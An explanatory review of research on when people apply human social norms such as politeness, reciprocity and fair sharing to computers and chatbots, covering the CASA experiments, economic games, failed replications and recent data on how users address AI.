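# When people do and do not apply human social norms to machines

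## What does it mean to apply a social norm to a machine?

People follow many unwritten rules with one another, such as saying thank you, returning favours, dividing things fairly and keeping their word. Since the early 1990s researchers have asked whether people also apply such rules to machines, and their results are hard to reconcile. The communication researcher Clifford Nass and his colleagues found that computer users were polite to computers and returned their favours, even though they knew they were dealing with machines. Their claim that people automatically apply social rules to computers is known as "computers are social actors", or CASA. Later experimenters found that people often cooperate less with a partner they believe to be a machine, an effect called the machine penalty. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) review both lines of work in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*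 and treat both findings as well supported.

It is hard to say what applying a social norm to a machine means, because the same person could easily follow one norm with a machine and break another on the same day. A woman asks a chatbot to shorten a cover letter, reads the result and types "thank you" before she closes the window. Her thanks does not improve the letter, and she would readily agree that the program does not mind either way. In China, a man who is late with a monthly loan payment tells the lender's AI caller that he will pay by the next evening, and then does not. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that late borrowers made fewer promises to AI callers than to human ones and were less likely to keep those they did make.

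### The two expectations behind a norm

A social norm is a rule that people follow because they expect others to follow it and believe others think they should too. Philosophers call the first belief an empirical expectation and the second a normative expectation. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, adds that people want to conform to a norm only if they have these expectations. People brush their teeth whether or not their neighbours do, so tooth-brushing is a shared habit rather than a social norm. But few employees would ask for a salary in proportion to their education if they expected their co-workers to use seniority instead.

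A norm can exist without showing in behaviour. Bicchieri cites the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's account of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help that they would later have to repay. They knew the norm of returning favours and avoided situations where it would apply. For this reason the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) warns against identifying norms either with what people do or with what they believe ought to happen. Likewise, if someone cheats a computer, the cheating alone does not show whether they think no rule applies or are knowingly breaking one.

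Under Bicchieri's definition, a rule R is a social norm for situations of type S in a population P when enough members of P know that R exists and applies to S, and prefer to conform to it if they expect enough of P to conform and believe that enough of P expects them to conform. For some people, this preference also depends on believing that others might penalise a breach. Whether people apply a norm to a machine therefore depends largely on whether they count the interaction as a situation of type S. Norms lapse outside the situations they cover; the norm of reciprocating a gift, for example, may lapse if the gift was a bribe. The late borrower may take promises very seriously but not count words spoken to an automated caller as a promise.

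The definition also doesn't require the partner to share the population's expectations. A parent who tells a child to say "please" to a voice assistant holds a normative expectation about how to treat a machine, and the child who obeys follows a norm towards something that has no expectations. So people can apply norms to machines without thinking that machines are people.

Bicchieri also stresses that people often comply with norms automatically. A cue in the situation calls up a rule from memory, and they act on it without deliberating. They are more likely to deliberate when the consequences are large, when others will hold them to account, or when they feel tempted to shirk. One possible explanation of the two cases is that people type "thank you" automatically but deliberate before parting with money.

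### Courtesy, impressions and obligation

Yasseri and colleagues write that computer users apply "norms of politeness, reciprocity, and personality judgements". This phrase, which is typical of the field, covers three quite different things.

Politeness is a courtesy, meaning social behaviour that takes almost no effort or sacrifice, such as saying please or softening criticism. In Nass's best-known experiment, people were polite to a computer in this sense, rating it more kindly when that same computer asked for the rating. Bicchieri classes rules of etiquette as conventions because following them does not clash with self-interest, and she keeps "social norm" for rules that often do clash with it. Most researchers who study machines use the term more broadly.

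Nass and colleagues (1993), in *Anthropomorphism, Agency, & Ethopoeia*, found that experienced computer users judged a computer's praise of others friendlier than its praise of itself, and its criticism of others less friendly than its criticism of itself. People judge one another by the same standards. But a personality judgement is an impression and doesn't oblige anyone to do anything, so someone can find a voice assistant charming and still switch it off mid-sentence.

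Reciprocity can involve obligation, a felt duty to another party that may require sacrifice, such as a duty to keep a promise or share fairly. Obligation is the hardest of the three to establish because people can do what a duty requires for other reasons. For example, a wholly selfish person may cooperate throughout a long series of exchanges with a program that rewards cooperation and punishes cheating. Yasseri and colleagues therefore distinguish responding to a partner's actions from feeling obliged to return them. The clearest evidence of obligation comes from encounters where people honour it even though doing so costs them money and breaking it would bring no retaliation.

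### Responding socially without believing in a mind

Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits, such as feelings or intentions, to something that is not human. Designers encourage it with humanlike cues such as a voice, a face, a name, a job title or the word "I". Lombard and Xu (2021) argue in *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century* that a face, eye gaze, gestures, a human-sounding voice or a humanlike or animal-like shape can each provoke a social response on its own. They rank language as a weaker cue because its effect varies so much with the wording. That ranking predates today's chatbots and probably underrates language. Yasseri and colleagues note that fluent conversation alone can make a system seem intentional or socially aware.

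People can also see a machine as having some mental abilities and not others. Mind perception is the degree to which people credit a thing with the ability to act, which psychologists call agency, and the ability to feel, which they call experience. The distinction comes from *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007), in which volunteers judged characters that included a frog, a baby, an adult woman, God and a sociable robot. According to the summary in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026), they rated a typical human high on both dimensions, a dog high on experience but low on agency, and the robot moderate on agency and low on experience.

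The two dimensions affect moral judgments differently. Bower, in *Two dimensions of mind perception*, reports that the volunteers thought characters high in agency deserved punishment for a misdeed, and most wanted to avoid harming characters high in experience. If people see an AI caller as they saw the robot, they will blame it fairly easily but find it rather hard to believe they have wronged it. The borrower can grant that it dials, listens and answers, and still think his broken promise has hurt nobody.

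These perceptions depend on how a machine is presented as well as how it is designed. In a 2025 experiment, *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, US adults without special knowledge of AI watched videos that presented large language models, the systems behind chatbots, as machines, tools or companions. The presentation affected which mental capacities people attributed to the models.

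A person need not believe a machine has a mind to treat it socially. Nass and Youngme Moon explained the early results as mindlessness, in which people given enough cues "prematurely commit to overly simplistic scripts drawn in the past". They reserved the word anthropomorphism for a sincere belief that the object has human characteristics, and they thought their participants held no such belief. Later researchers used the term more loosely, and Lombard and Xu now distinguish mindless anthropomorphism, which strong cues trigger, from mindful anthropomorphism, as when a driver deliberately names a beloved car.

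The mindless account also has a problem. Lombard and Xu cite an experiment in which some participants laughed when a robot greeted them, which suggests that they noticed the greeting was odd and found it funny. What people say about machine minds can also differ from how they reason about them. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* cites research in which most indirect measures, such as how people predict a robot's behaviour, diverged from their answers when asked directly whether it has a mind. A user's denial that a chatbot has feelings is therefore weak evidence of how that user will treat it.

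### Five games that put a price on a norm

Economists test whether people follow a norm at their own expense by having them play simple games for real money. Kimbrough and Vostroknutov (2015) argue that people bring social norms from ordinary life into these games and differ mainly in how sensitive they are to norms. On that view, an experiment with a machine tests whether players still apply those norms. Bartoš and Levely (2023) set out the standard rules of the games in *Measuring Social Preferences in Developing Economies*.

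The dictator game measures the norm of sharing. One player receives a sum of money, such as $10, decides how much to give to a second player, and keeps the rest. The second player has no say. A purely selfish player would give nothing, but most people give something.

The ultimatum game adds a veto. If the proposer offers $2 out of $10, the responder can accept, which gives the proposer $8 and the responder $2, or refuse, which leaves both with nothing. The game measures the norm of fairness, more cleanly through the responder's choice, since a proposer may make a decent offer only to avoid a refusal.

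In the trust game, an investor sends money to a trustee, the experimenter triples it, and the trustee returns as much of it as they like. At the worldwide averages Bartoš and Levely report, an investor with $10 would send $5, and the trustee would receive $15 and return about $5.55. Researchers use the amount sent to measure trust and the amount returned to measure the norm of reciprocity.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With Bicchieri's payoffs, each gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $4 and the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so the game measures the norm of cooperation.

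The public goods game extends the same conflict to a group and measures the norm of contributing one's share. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) used a version in which four players each start a round with 100 tokens and put any number into a shared account. The experimenters multiply the total by 1.5 and divide it equally among the players. If everyone puts in everything, each player ends with 150 tokens. If one player puts in nothing and the others put in everything, that player ends with 212.5 and the others with 112.5 each.

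No game isolates a single motive. Bartoš and Levely point out, for example, that a gift in the dictator game may come from altruism, a dislike of inequality or compliance with a norm. Machine partners complicate this further because a computer has no use for money. Either someone else gets the money or no one does, and players' assumptions about this may matter as much as their view of the machine.

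Defection is also ambiguous. Bicchieri's norm follower ranks mutual cooperation first, mutual defection second, exploiting a cooperator third and being exploited last. Such a person cooperates when they expect cooperation and defects otherwise, so the norm turns a conflict into a coordination problem. Someone who defects against a machine may therefore expect it to defect, or may expect it to cooperate and see nothing wrong in taking the $4. Yasseri and colleagues raise the second possibility, that people count on a machine's cooperation but feel less bound to return it. The choice alone does not distinguish these explanations, so experimenters have to ask players what they expected.

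### What a partner is and what people are told it is

A chatbot and a human differ in what they do and in what people believe about them. The AI debt collectors, for instance, held shorter conversations than the human ones, so a difference in their results could come from the calls themselves, the borrowers' knowledge that a machine was calling, or both. The total difference may be all that matters to a lender choosing between them, but finding out whether people apply norms to machines requires isolating the part that comes from people's beliefs about who or what is calling.

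Researchers isolate that part with a label, which is what they tell participants about a partner's identity, whether or not it is true. Disclosure, a narrower term, means truthfully telling people that the other party is a machine. Yasseri and colleagues describe how Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019) used both in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Participants played either a person or a program, and the researchers told some of them the truth about their partner and lied to others. Any difference between participants who knew they faced the program and those who thought it was a person must come from the label, since both groups had the same partner. Comparing participants who all thought they faced a person, though some faced the program, isolates the effect of how the partner played.

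Mutzner and colleagues used a simpler version, in which every group in a public goods game had three people and one program. They told some groups that the fourth player was human and others that it was an AI. The program followed the same set of strategies under either label, so the design measures the effect of the label but cannot show how people would respond to an actual human fourth player.

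Calling a partner "AI" may lead participants to make assumptions about its competence or about who owns the program, beyond the fact that it is not human. The description of a game can change how people play it even when no machine is involved. Bartoš and Levely cite an experiment in which people contributed more to a public good when the researchers presented it as a social event than when they presented it as an investment. Participants may also doubt the description. When Mutzner and colleagues asked afterwards, 44 of their 236 participants said they had at some point doubted whether their group was exactly as described.

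## What did the first experiments show?

Through the 1990s, Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford University ran dozens of experiments on how people treat computers and other media. They nearly always took an established finding about how people treat one another, replaced one of the people with a computer, and repeated the experiment to see whether the finding held. Reeves and Nass (1996), in *The Media Equation*, counted thirty-five such studies and concluded that people respond to media much as they do to real people and places.

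Most of the best-known experiments measured how courteous participants were or what impressions they formed. In one experiment on reciprocity, participants did less than a minute of extra work for a computer.

### The politeness experiment

People usually give a kinder opinion of someone when that person asks for it than when a third party does. Reeves and Nass illustrate this with Ed Koch, the mayor of New York, who used to ask crowds "How am I doing?" Someone he asked in person would probably say he was doing well, but might give a pollster a less flattering answer that evening. If people extend this rule to computers, they should rate a computer more kindly when it asks for the rating than when another computer does.

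Nass, Steuer and Tauber published the first test in *Computers are social actors* (1994), and Nass, Moon and Carney (1999) reported it again alongside a second study. Heyselaar rebuilt the experiment from its original scripts and describes each step in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (2023).

Participants used a computer that displayed only text and buttons. In a tutoring session, it showed them 20 facts about American life, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on a first date, and after each one they indicated how much they already knew about it. To make the session feel like an interaction rather than a reading exercise, the experimenters said the computer would choose facts from a pool of 1,000 based on these answers. Everyone actually saw the same 20 facts in the same order.

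Participants then took a multiple-choice test of 12 questions, such as what percentage of Americans marry their high-school prom date. The questions had no correct answers, but the computer told every participant that they had got the same eight right. As it went through the questions, it also praised its own tutoring, with messages such as "this computer performed extremely well". The praise made it clear what a polite answer would be. Otherwise, the researchers removed anything that might suggest a person. The program had no voice or picture, and it never used the word "I" or mentioned feelings.

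Finally, participants rated the tutoring and scoring sessions on 21 adjectives, including "helpful", "friendly" and "competent". Only this step differed between groups. One group answered on the computer that had tutored them, another on an identical computer nearby, and a third on paper.

The ten participants who stayed at the same computer gave an average score of 5.6, against 4.5 from the ten who moved to the other one. Which computer they used accounted for about 36% of the variation in scores, a very large effect for social psychology. The answers given on the same computer were also more alike, with an average spread of 2.0 against 2.5. Nass and his colleagues had predicted this too, because white lies tend to be more alike than honest opinions.

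The paper group also gave lower ratings than the same-computer group, so the position of the second computer probably did not cause the difference. In the second study, 30 more people heard the facts and the self-praise in recorded human speech, and the pattern was the same. Reeves and Nass were struck that the voice made people no more polite than plain text had.

The first study had 30 people in three groups according to the 1999 article, but 22 people in two groups according to Reeves and Nass, who describe a separate follow-up with the paper questionnaire. Either way, the groups averaged only about ten people.

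The experiment measured courtesy. A kind rating took no more effort than a harsh one, and neither had consequences for the person who gave it.

### Favours, secrets, teams and stereotypes

Fogg and Nass (1997) wrote in *How Users Reciprocate to Computers* that earlier experiments had shown changes in attitude but no clear change in behaviour, so they tested whether people would also act on a social rule. They divided 76 people into four groups of 19 and gave everyone two tasks. In the first, the computer appeared to search the web for information that the participant needed. Half the participants got very useful results and half got mediocre ones. In the second, participants could help a computer build a colour palette suited to human vision by comparing colours on the screen, and they chose how many comparisons to make. Half did this on the computer that had run the search and half on an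 identical one.

Among people who had received useful results, those who stayed at the same computer made 11.0 comparisons on average and worked for 104 seconds, while those who moved made 5.9 and worked for 60. Those who stayed got more comparisons right, 4.47 against 3.19. Fogg and Nass took this as a sign of better work, although the correct ones may be a smaller share of the comparisons attempted. There was also some evidence of retaliation, as people who had received mediocre results made more mistakes if they stayed at the same computer than if they moved.

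Of the early experiments, this one came closest to measuring whether people would make a sacrifice for a computer. Participants gave up time to help a computer that had helped them, and the comparison with an identical machine makes it hard to explain their effort by good mood or interest in the task. But the extra help took about 44 seconds, roughly as long as giving a stranger directions, so the result shows only that people apply the norm of returning favours to a computer when the favour is small.

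*Intimate Exchanges* (Moon, 2000) reports two experiments on whether consumers would tell a computer private things about themselves. In the first, their willingness depended on reciprocity (whether the computer offered information about itself before asking for theirs) and on the order in which the questions led up to intimate ones. The second showed that such an exchange could also affect how people behaved in later interactions.

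Telling a secret can lead to embarrassment or lost privacy, so Moon measured an act that was at least potentially risky. It is hard to say how risky, though. Reeves and Nass mention good evidence that people are more truthful with a computer than with another person when answering sensitive questions. If they expect a computer not to judge them, confiding in it may be easy because they do not regard it as a person.

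For *Can computers be teammates?* (1996), Nass, Fogg and Moon borrowed a standard exercise from the study of groups. They asked 56 students to imagine being stranded in a desert and to rank 12 items, including a flashlight, a pistol and two quarts of vodka, by their importance for survival. Each student then saw a computer's ranking, discussed the items with it by typing, and ranked them again. The computer's ranking was a scrambled version of the student's own, so everyone faced the same amount of disagreement.

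The researchers tested whether a shared name or a shared evaluation would make students treat a computer as a teammate. They told some students that they were on the "blue team" with the "blue computer", and others that they were a "blue individual" working with a "green computer". Separately, they told half the students that they and the computer would receive the same evaluation, and the other half that they would be evaluated on their own work alone. The shared evaluation affected everything the researchers measured. Students who expected it felt more like part of a team, saw the computer as more similar to themselves, found its information better and friendlier, and moved their final rankings closer to the computer's. The team name did not affect any measure.

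Most of these results are impressions that participants reported. The students did change their rankings, which is behaviour, but they sacrificed nothing for the computer, and a student whose mark depends partly on a computer has an ordinary reason to pay attention to its advice. The failure of the team name is also awkward for the claim that people treat computers as they treat each other. In the human research that Nass and colleagues cite, badges and a room with the team's name on the door were enough to make people give more weight to messages from team members. They suggested that a name may work among people only when it implies a shared fate, but they did not test this with a human group.

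The experiment on gender stereotypes measured only people's impressions. Nass, Moon and Green (1997) had 40 people work with computers that spoke in male or female voices. They removed every other hint of gender and did not mislead anyone about the source of the voices. They found all three stereotypes they tested for. Jones and Zellou (2024) report in *Voice accentedness, but not gender, affects social responses to a computer tutor* that participants in the original rated computers with female voices as more knowledgeable about love and relationships and those with male voices as more knowledgeable about computers. Their own updated version of the experiment found no effect of the voice's gender.

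Other experiments from the group also measured impressions. *Silicon sycophants* (Fogg and Nass, 1997) tested flattery on 41 people. Griffin's textbook chapter, also titled *The Media Equation*, reports that participants found flattering computers more helpful and likeable than critical ones. In *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?* (Nass, Moon and colleagues, 1995), 48 people did the desert exercise with a computer that had either a dominant or a submissive style. The dominant one, "Max", told them that they should definitely rate the flashlight higher, while the submissive one, "Linus", suggested that perhaps they should. Griffin reports that students preferred the computer whose style resembled their own.

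### Evolved responses and learned scripts

For the politeness experiments, Nass and his colleagues chose people who should have known that computers don't need politeness. All of them used computers daily, and many wrote their own programs. When the researchers explained their prediction afterwards, every participant was confident that they had not softened their ratings out of politeness and never would. Nobody had guessed that the study was about politeness. Reeves and Nass concluded that people responded politely automatically and without being aware of it.

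Reeves and Nass offer an evolutionary explanation. For nearly all of the roughly 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed, anything that behaved socially was a person, so it was safe to respond to it as one without thinking. Our brains evolved in that world, but we now deal with machines that use language and take turns. Reeves and Nass describe a US congressional hearing on television violence where the entertainer Shari Lewis brought her hand puppet, Lamb Chop. After the puppet gave its opinion, a senator asked, "Miss Lewis, do you agree with Lamb Chop?" and none of the senators laughed right away.

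On this account, people respond socially to a machine even when they know it is a machine. They can override the response, as when a frightened viewer keeps repeating that it is only a movie, but this takes effort and is hard to keep up, and the viewer has trouble following the plot. The social response returns once their attention moves elsewhere.

Nass and Moon put more weight on habit. They took their idea of mindlessness from the psychologist Ellen Langer, who argued that a familiar script also draws attention away from whatever does not fit it. Computers provide many cues for such scripts because they produce words, respond to what the user has just done, and do jobs that people used to do, such as teaching. Nass and Moon call politeness and reciprocity "overlearned", meaning that people have practised them so often that they no longer need to think about them. Labels can have a similar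 effect. In another of their experiments, viewers thought programmes were better when they watched them on a television set labelled as a specialist than on one labelled as a generalist.

The evolutionary and habit accounts are compatible, but they lead to different expectations about the future. If the response evolved, it should not change within decades, and Reeves and Nass wrote that "*all* people automatically and unconsciously respond socially" to media, whatever their age or expertise. If the response is a habit, people who grow up with computers might well learn a separate set of habits for them. None of the 1990s experiments could distinguish the two accounts, because each tested one generation at one time. Politeness also seems unlikely to be pure instinct. Reeves and Nass describe its rules as a centrepiece of childhood, so evolution could at most explain why people treat a talking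 machine as something to which those rules apply.

The habit account also predicts that people more practised with computers should slip into social scripts more readily, because they pay less attention while using them. Johnson and Gardner (2007), in *The Media Equation and team formation*, describe an earlier experiment by Johnson and two colleagues that found this effect. Experienced users flattered by a computer tended to believe the flattery, felt better and rated the computer's performance more highly, while inexperienced users did not.

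Johnson and Gardner's own follow-up, however, shows a weakness in the theory. They put some of 60 students into teams that included a computer. The experienced students rated the computer's information lower and moved their rankings away from its suggestions. Johnson and Gardner counted this as a social response too, arguing that people often judge a disappointing member of their own group more harshly than an outsider. They may be right, but if warmth and coldness towards a computer both count as treating it like a person, it is hard to say what result would count against the theory.

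### Do people believe in a mind, or think of the programmer?

Nass and his colleagues gave two reasons to doubt a simpler explanation of the politeness result, that people believe at some level that a computer has feelings to hurt. Their participants were experienced users, who were unlikely to believe this, and they firmly denied being polite, which would be strange if they thought politeness was called for. A later experiment, *Anthropomorphism of computers*, tested the question more directly by varying whether a health website had a humanlike character and how interactive it was. Its results favoured a mindless tendency over a conscious belief as the explanation.

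Participants' denials make conscious belief an unlikely explanation of the results, but they don't clearly distinguish an automatic response from an unacknowledged belief. Reeves and Nass argue that people cannot report their own social responses to media because those responses are not conscious. If so, a denial rules out only beliefs that the person is aware of holding. A half-formed sense that the machine would mind might also go unnoticed.

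Another explanation is that people are being polite to the programmer. Reeves and Nass heard this often, usually from people who said they might well be polite to a computer, but only because a real person had written the software. On this view the behaviour isn't irrational or specific to computers, and giving a computer a kind rating is like complimenting an author on a book.

The politeness experiment contains evidence against the idea that participants were being polite to the programmer or the researchers. Participants who had used two computers said they assumed that the same person had programmed both. If they were sparing that person's feelings, they had as much reason to do so on the second computer as on the first, yet they were more critical on the second. Wanting to please the researchers would not explain the difference either, since the researchers were the same whichever computer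 asked the questions. When asked, no participant said they had been thinking of a programmer.

Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, ran two experiments to test whether people using a computer always have the programmer in mind. In the first, all participants had an identical interaction on a computer, but the researchers told some that they were dealing with the computer and others that they were dealing with the programmers who wrote the software. This information should make no difference if people always have the programmer in mind, but the two groups responded differently. In the second experiment, the researchers replaced the programmer with a "networker", an imagined person in another room, and again found differences.

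These experiments make the programmer explanation hard to defend as a general account. By default, people using a computer do not respond as they would if they thought they were communicating with its programmer through it.

The same result is a problem for the claim that media equal real life, though. Both groups saw the same thing on the screen, yet people responded differently to a computer than to a person. Johnson and Gardner review other experiments of this kind and report that most found the same sort of social response to both, but a weaker one to the computer. In one, participants who thought their partner was a person showed more amusement, made more sociable remarks and spent longer on the task than those who thought it was a computer, but they didn't find their partner more likeable or make more jokes to it. Johnson and Gardner therefore prefer to think of social responses to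 technology as a matter of degree.

### Identity, money and sample size

Most of the early experiments could not have detected a difference between how people treat computers and how they treat other people. In the politeness and reciprocity studies, for example, every participant knew that they were dealing with a computer, and the comparison was between one computer and another. A gap between the two computers shows that people applied a social rule to some extent, but not how much politeness or help a person in the computer's place would have received. Reeves and Nass inferred that people treat computers and humans equivalently because the results ran in the same direction as earlier findings about people. Measuring the difference would have required telling some participants that they were dealing with a person, as Sundar and Nass did.

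Nobody in these experiments also had to split money with a computer, or give up a larger payment to treat it fairly, as players do in economists' games. A person who rates a computer kindly and spends 44 seconds comparing colours for it might still keep all the money in such a game.

The samples were small even for their time. The politeness experiment had ten people per group, the team experiment 14 and the reciprocity experiment 19, and many of the participants were university students. Heyselaar calculated that a two-group comparison needs 64 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. With ten per group, the chance is below one in five, and small studies that do detect an effect tend to overestimate its size. If the true effect were as large as Nass and his colleagues reported, an experiment with ten people per group would detect it more often than not,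 and a larger one should detect it easily. Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment with 132 people and found no difference between the two computers.

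## Do people still respond to machines this way?

Nobody repeated the politeness experiment exactly until 2022, nearly thirty years after the original, when Heyselaar ran it with 132 participants from the volunteer pool of Radboud University in the Netherlands. Three-quarters were women, and the average age was just under 23. After the tutoring session, 74 participants rated the computer's performance on the same machine, while the other 58 did so on an identical machine in the next room.

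Both groups gave the computer an average score of 5.7, compared with 5.6 and 4.5 in the original study. The second sign of politeness was also missing, because ratings were no more uniform at the same computer (a spread of 2.2) than at the other one (2.1).

The two results differ too much for bad luck in the second study to explain. The original difference was about one and a half standard deviations. A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between one person's score and the average. The new difference was 0.03 standard deviations in the opposite direction, and with groups of this size the margin of error is about a third of a standard deviation either way. The replication therefore rules out an effect close to the original size, but not a small one.

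The replication had no human tutor for comparison, so it can't show whether these students would have been kinder to a person. The facts about prom dates, which the researchers had chosen for students at Stanford, may also have seemed odd to people in Nijmegen.

### Novelty, chance or the cloud

Heyselaar attributes the change to a novelty effect, in which people respond strongly to a new technology and then less strongly as they get used to it. Participants in the 1990s used their computers mostly for e-mail and word processing, so a machine that taught them, marked their answers and praised its own performance was a new experience. Robot tutors seem to show the same effect. Children at first learn more from them than from ordinary teaching, but the advantage shrinks after three weeks.

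Earlier experiments also appear to fit when Heyselaar sorts them by how new the technology was. People responded socially to a voice-activated navigation system in 2005, to a lost robot asking for help in 2016 and to Amazon's assistant Alexa, but not to a text chatbot in 2003 or to robots in 2021. But Heyselaar sorted the experiments after the results were in, and some of the sorting looks forced. Few people had talked to a chatbot by 2003, and robots would have had to stop being a novelty between 2016 and 2021, though most people had probably still never spoken to one by then. Smartphones don't fit either. *Building a Stronger CASA* (Gambino, Fox and Ratan, 2020) lists a 2018 experiment on politeness to smartphones among the findings that support the original claim, and 81% of American adults owned a smartphone by 2019.

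A simpler explanation is that the original result was misleading because the study had only ten people per group. If so, larger studies should find little politeness towards any machine, new or old. Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020) tested for politeness towards robots in a conceptual replication, which tests an old idea with new materials, and their data did not support their hypotheses. Their study is the only replication of Nass, Moon and Carney's *Are People Polite to Computers?* (1999) in the atlas kept by the open-science group FORRT, which lists it as a failure. Robots were still unusual in 2020, so the result also fits poorly with the novelty explanation.

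The successful replications vary in how closely they match the original question. Gambino and colleagues cite a 2009 experiment on whether people react politely to an animated character on a screen, which, like the smartphone study, comes close. Many others on their list show that techniques that work between people also work when a machine uses them. For example, a robot can persuade people by making one request to prepare them for the next, and drivers in a simulator did better when the car's voice matched their mood. Someone can give in to a persuasive robot without feeling a need to be polite to it, so these studies support the broad claim that machines provoke social responses but not the specific claim that failed in Nijmegen.

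Heyselaar also raises the possibility that people no longer see a second computer as separate from the first. In the early 1990s, the machine in the next room was plainly separate. Participants in 2022 may have assumed that the two computers shared data over the internet, so that a harsh rating typed into one would reach the other, and they may have been polite in both rooms. The scores partly fit this explanation. Both groups gave roughly the score that the polite group gave in the 1990s, well above the blunt group's 4.5, and the spread of their answers was also closer to the polite group's. But comparing raw scores across three decades and two countries is risky, and the 2022 students may simply have liked the tutor more.

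The original experiment's paper questionnaire could have helped settle this, but Heyselaar left it out because people may answer differently on paper anyway. If the students of 2022 were being polite to a networked computer, they would probably have been blunter on paper than on either machine. Researchers could also unplug the network cables in front of the participants, or ask them afterwards whether they had assumed the computers were connected.

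Chatbots make the problem worse. Someone can use ChatGPT on a phone and then on an office computer and think of it as the same chatbot. Anyone repeating the experiment with ChatGPT would first have to decide what counts as giving an opinion of it to something other than ChatGPT.

The small original sample probably explains most of the shrinkage in the effect. But it can't explain why other researchers found some politeness to phones and animated characters, and one replication, run at one time, can't show whether a smaller effect once existed and then faded.

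### Scripts made for machines

Both CASA and the novelty account assume that people have one set of social habits, learned from other people, which they either apply to a machine or don't. Gambino and colleagues propose that people now have a second set.

Gambino and colleagues start from the script, a mental model of how a familiar situation usually goes, such as ordering a beer at the local bar. People stretch a script to cover new situations that resemble the old one, so they can order an unfamiliar drink in an unfamiliar bar. In the 1990s computers that behaved socially were rare, so people borrowed the scripts they used with one another. Since then they have had much more practice with machines. Fewer than 40% of American households had a computer in 1997 and more than 80% did in 2016, and many people now talk to the same assistant every day. Gambino and colleagues argue that this practice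 has produced scripts for machines, which people follow as unthinkingly as the human ones. On this account, a man who says "weather tomorrow" to the speaker in his kitchen is following a script for speakers, not suppressing an urge to be polite.

They also consider another explanation for the experiments in which people did not treat computers socially. The participants may have run a private Turing test, concluded that they were dealing with a machine, and deliberately treated it as one. The two explanations predict different behavior when people are tired or distracted. Deliberate bluntness takes attention, so a distracted person should become polite again, just as the frightened film viewer described by Reeves and Nass becomes afraid again. If people are blunt out of habit, they should stay blunt even when distracted.

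If social responses to machines come only from novelty, they should fade as people get used to a device and return when a new kind of device comes along. If people instead learn scripts for machines, their responses should settle into a stable pattern, and they should treat a new device that they recognise as a voice assistant like other voice assistants from the start. Their responses may also grow over time, because a script can include behaviour that people adopted only after learning from experience that they could rely on the machine.

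People can treat machines differently from humans without being colder to them. Gambino and colleagues describe an experiment by Edwards and colleagues (2019) in which participants had the same scripted interaction with either a social robot or a person. In written comments, participants said the robot made them feel connected, but they described the human partner as impersonal. Perhaps they expected little of the robot and much more of the person.

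The proposal's weakness is that nobody has yet written down what the scripts contain. Gambino and colleagues call doing so the first step, and they recommend open-ended questions and long-term studies over more laboratory comparisons. Until researchers do this, the theory is compatible with almost any result, because people's scripts could produce rising, falling or steady responses.

### The same people, weeks later

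Only studies that follow the same people over time can distinguish a passing response from a learned one. In one that Heyselaar cites, participants talked to a chatbot over three weeks and rated their relationship with it. They were enthusiastic at first, but their scores for intimacy, believability and likability fell with every conversation. Gambino and colleagues similarly cite a finding that children's social responses to robots decreased over time, and think the children stopped applying human scripts because the robots did not live up to them.

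Other studies found that people came to respond more socially to machines over time. Kim and Lim (2019) followed people who used a collaborative assistant on their smartphones. These users did not trust it or regard it as a partner at first, but came to do so over two months. In another long-term experiment, people responded more socially to a robot that adapted to them than to one that didn't, and children learned more over two weeks from an adaptive robot. Some users of companion apps also form attachments.

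A novelty effect would not produce trust that starts at zero and grows for two months. The results may differ because the machines had different purposes. An assistant becomes more useful as it learns its owner's routines, while a chatbot that offers only conversation has to stay interesting, and chatbots of a few years ago soon ran out of things to say. People would probably also have rated a dull human acquaintance as less likable over three weeks. Since there was no human comparison, the falling scores may reflect the quality of the conversation more than any change in how people treat machines, and a present-day chatbot might do much better.

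These studies also measured mostly impressions, such as liking and trust, which can fade as a person gets bored with a chatbot even if they keep saying "please" to it.

### How people address chatbots now

Outside the laboratory, people show little courtesy to AI. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) classified the tone of users in 250,000 conversations with AI. The tone was blunt in 81.5% of them, meaning terse commands or bare requests, and neutral in another 11.6%. Only 5.6% were polite, with words like "please" or "thank you", hedged requests or some appreciation of the answer. A further 0.4% were deferential, as when a user apologises for asking, and 0.9% were rude.

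"Blunt" is a harsh word for some of these messages. Pasting in a paragraph and typing "translate to Spanish" would seem curt in an e-mail to a colleague, but not in a search box. Whether it is bad manners with a chatbot depends on which of these the user thinks a chatbot is more like.

Prompts to chatbots have also become less polite. According to *How To Do Things With Prompts* (2026), 16.2% of the prompts that told a chatbot to do something contained markers of politeness in 2023, and 10.9% did in 2025. Its explanation draws on a classic theory of politeness, in which people soften commands because commands threaten the other person's standing. On this account, a chatbot has no standing to threaten, so "please" serves no purpose and persists only as a habit from dealing with people. The decline would fit either novelty wearing off or the spread of machine scripts. It would also fit a change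 in users, because many people took up chatbots between 2023 and 2025, and the later arrivals may have been blunt from their first message.

*Mind your manners* (Lazebnik, Zalmanson and Mokryn, 2025) avoids that last problem with a controlled experiment comparing politeness towards AI and towards people among 1,684 participants. According to the summary in *No Universal Courtesy* (2026), politeness declined over a session in both cases but fell faster when the partner was an AI, and a humanlike avatar slowed the fall. The original politeness experiment lacked this comparison with a human partner. The results suggest that people are polite to machines at first but drop their manners sooner than they would with a person.

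In everyday use the pattern is less consistent. *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024) found that users rarely said "please" in their first message, but its use rose steeply after that and then fell. Thanks became more common up to the fourth turn and then levelled off, and they typically came in the user's last message. The paper suggests that people first treat the chatbot like a search engine, then talk to it more as they would to a person once it has answered them. After the first few messages, politeness therefore appears to decline if measured by "please" but not if measured by thanks.

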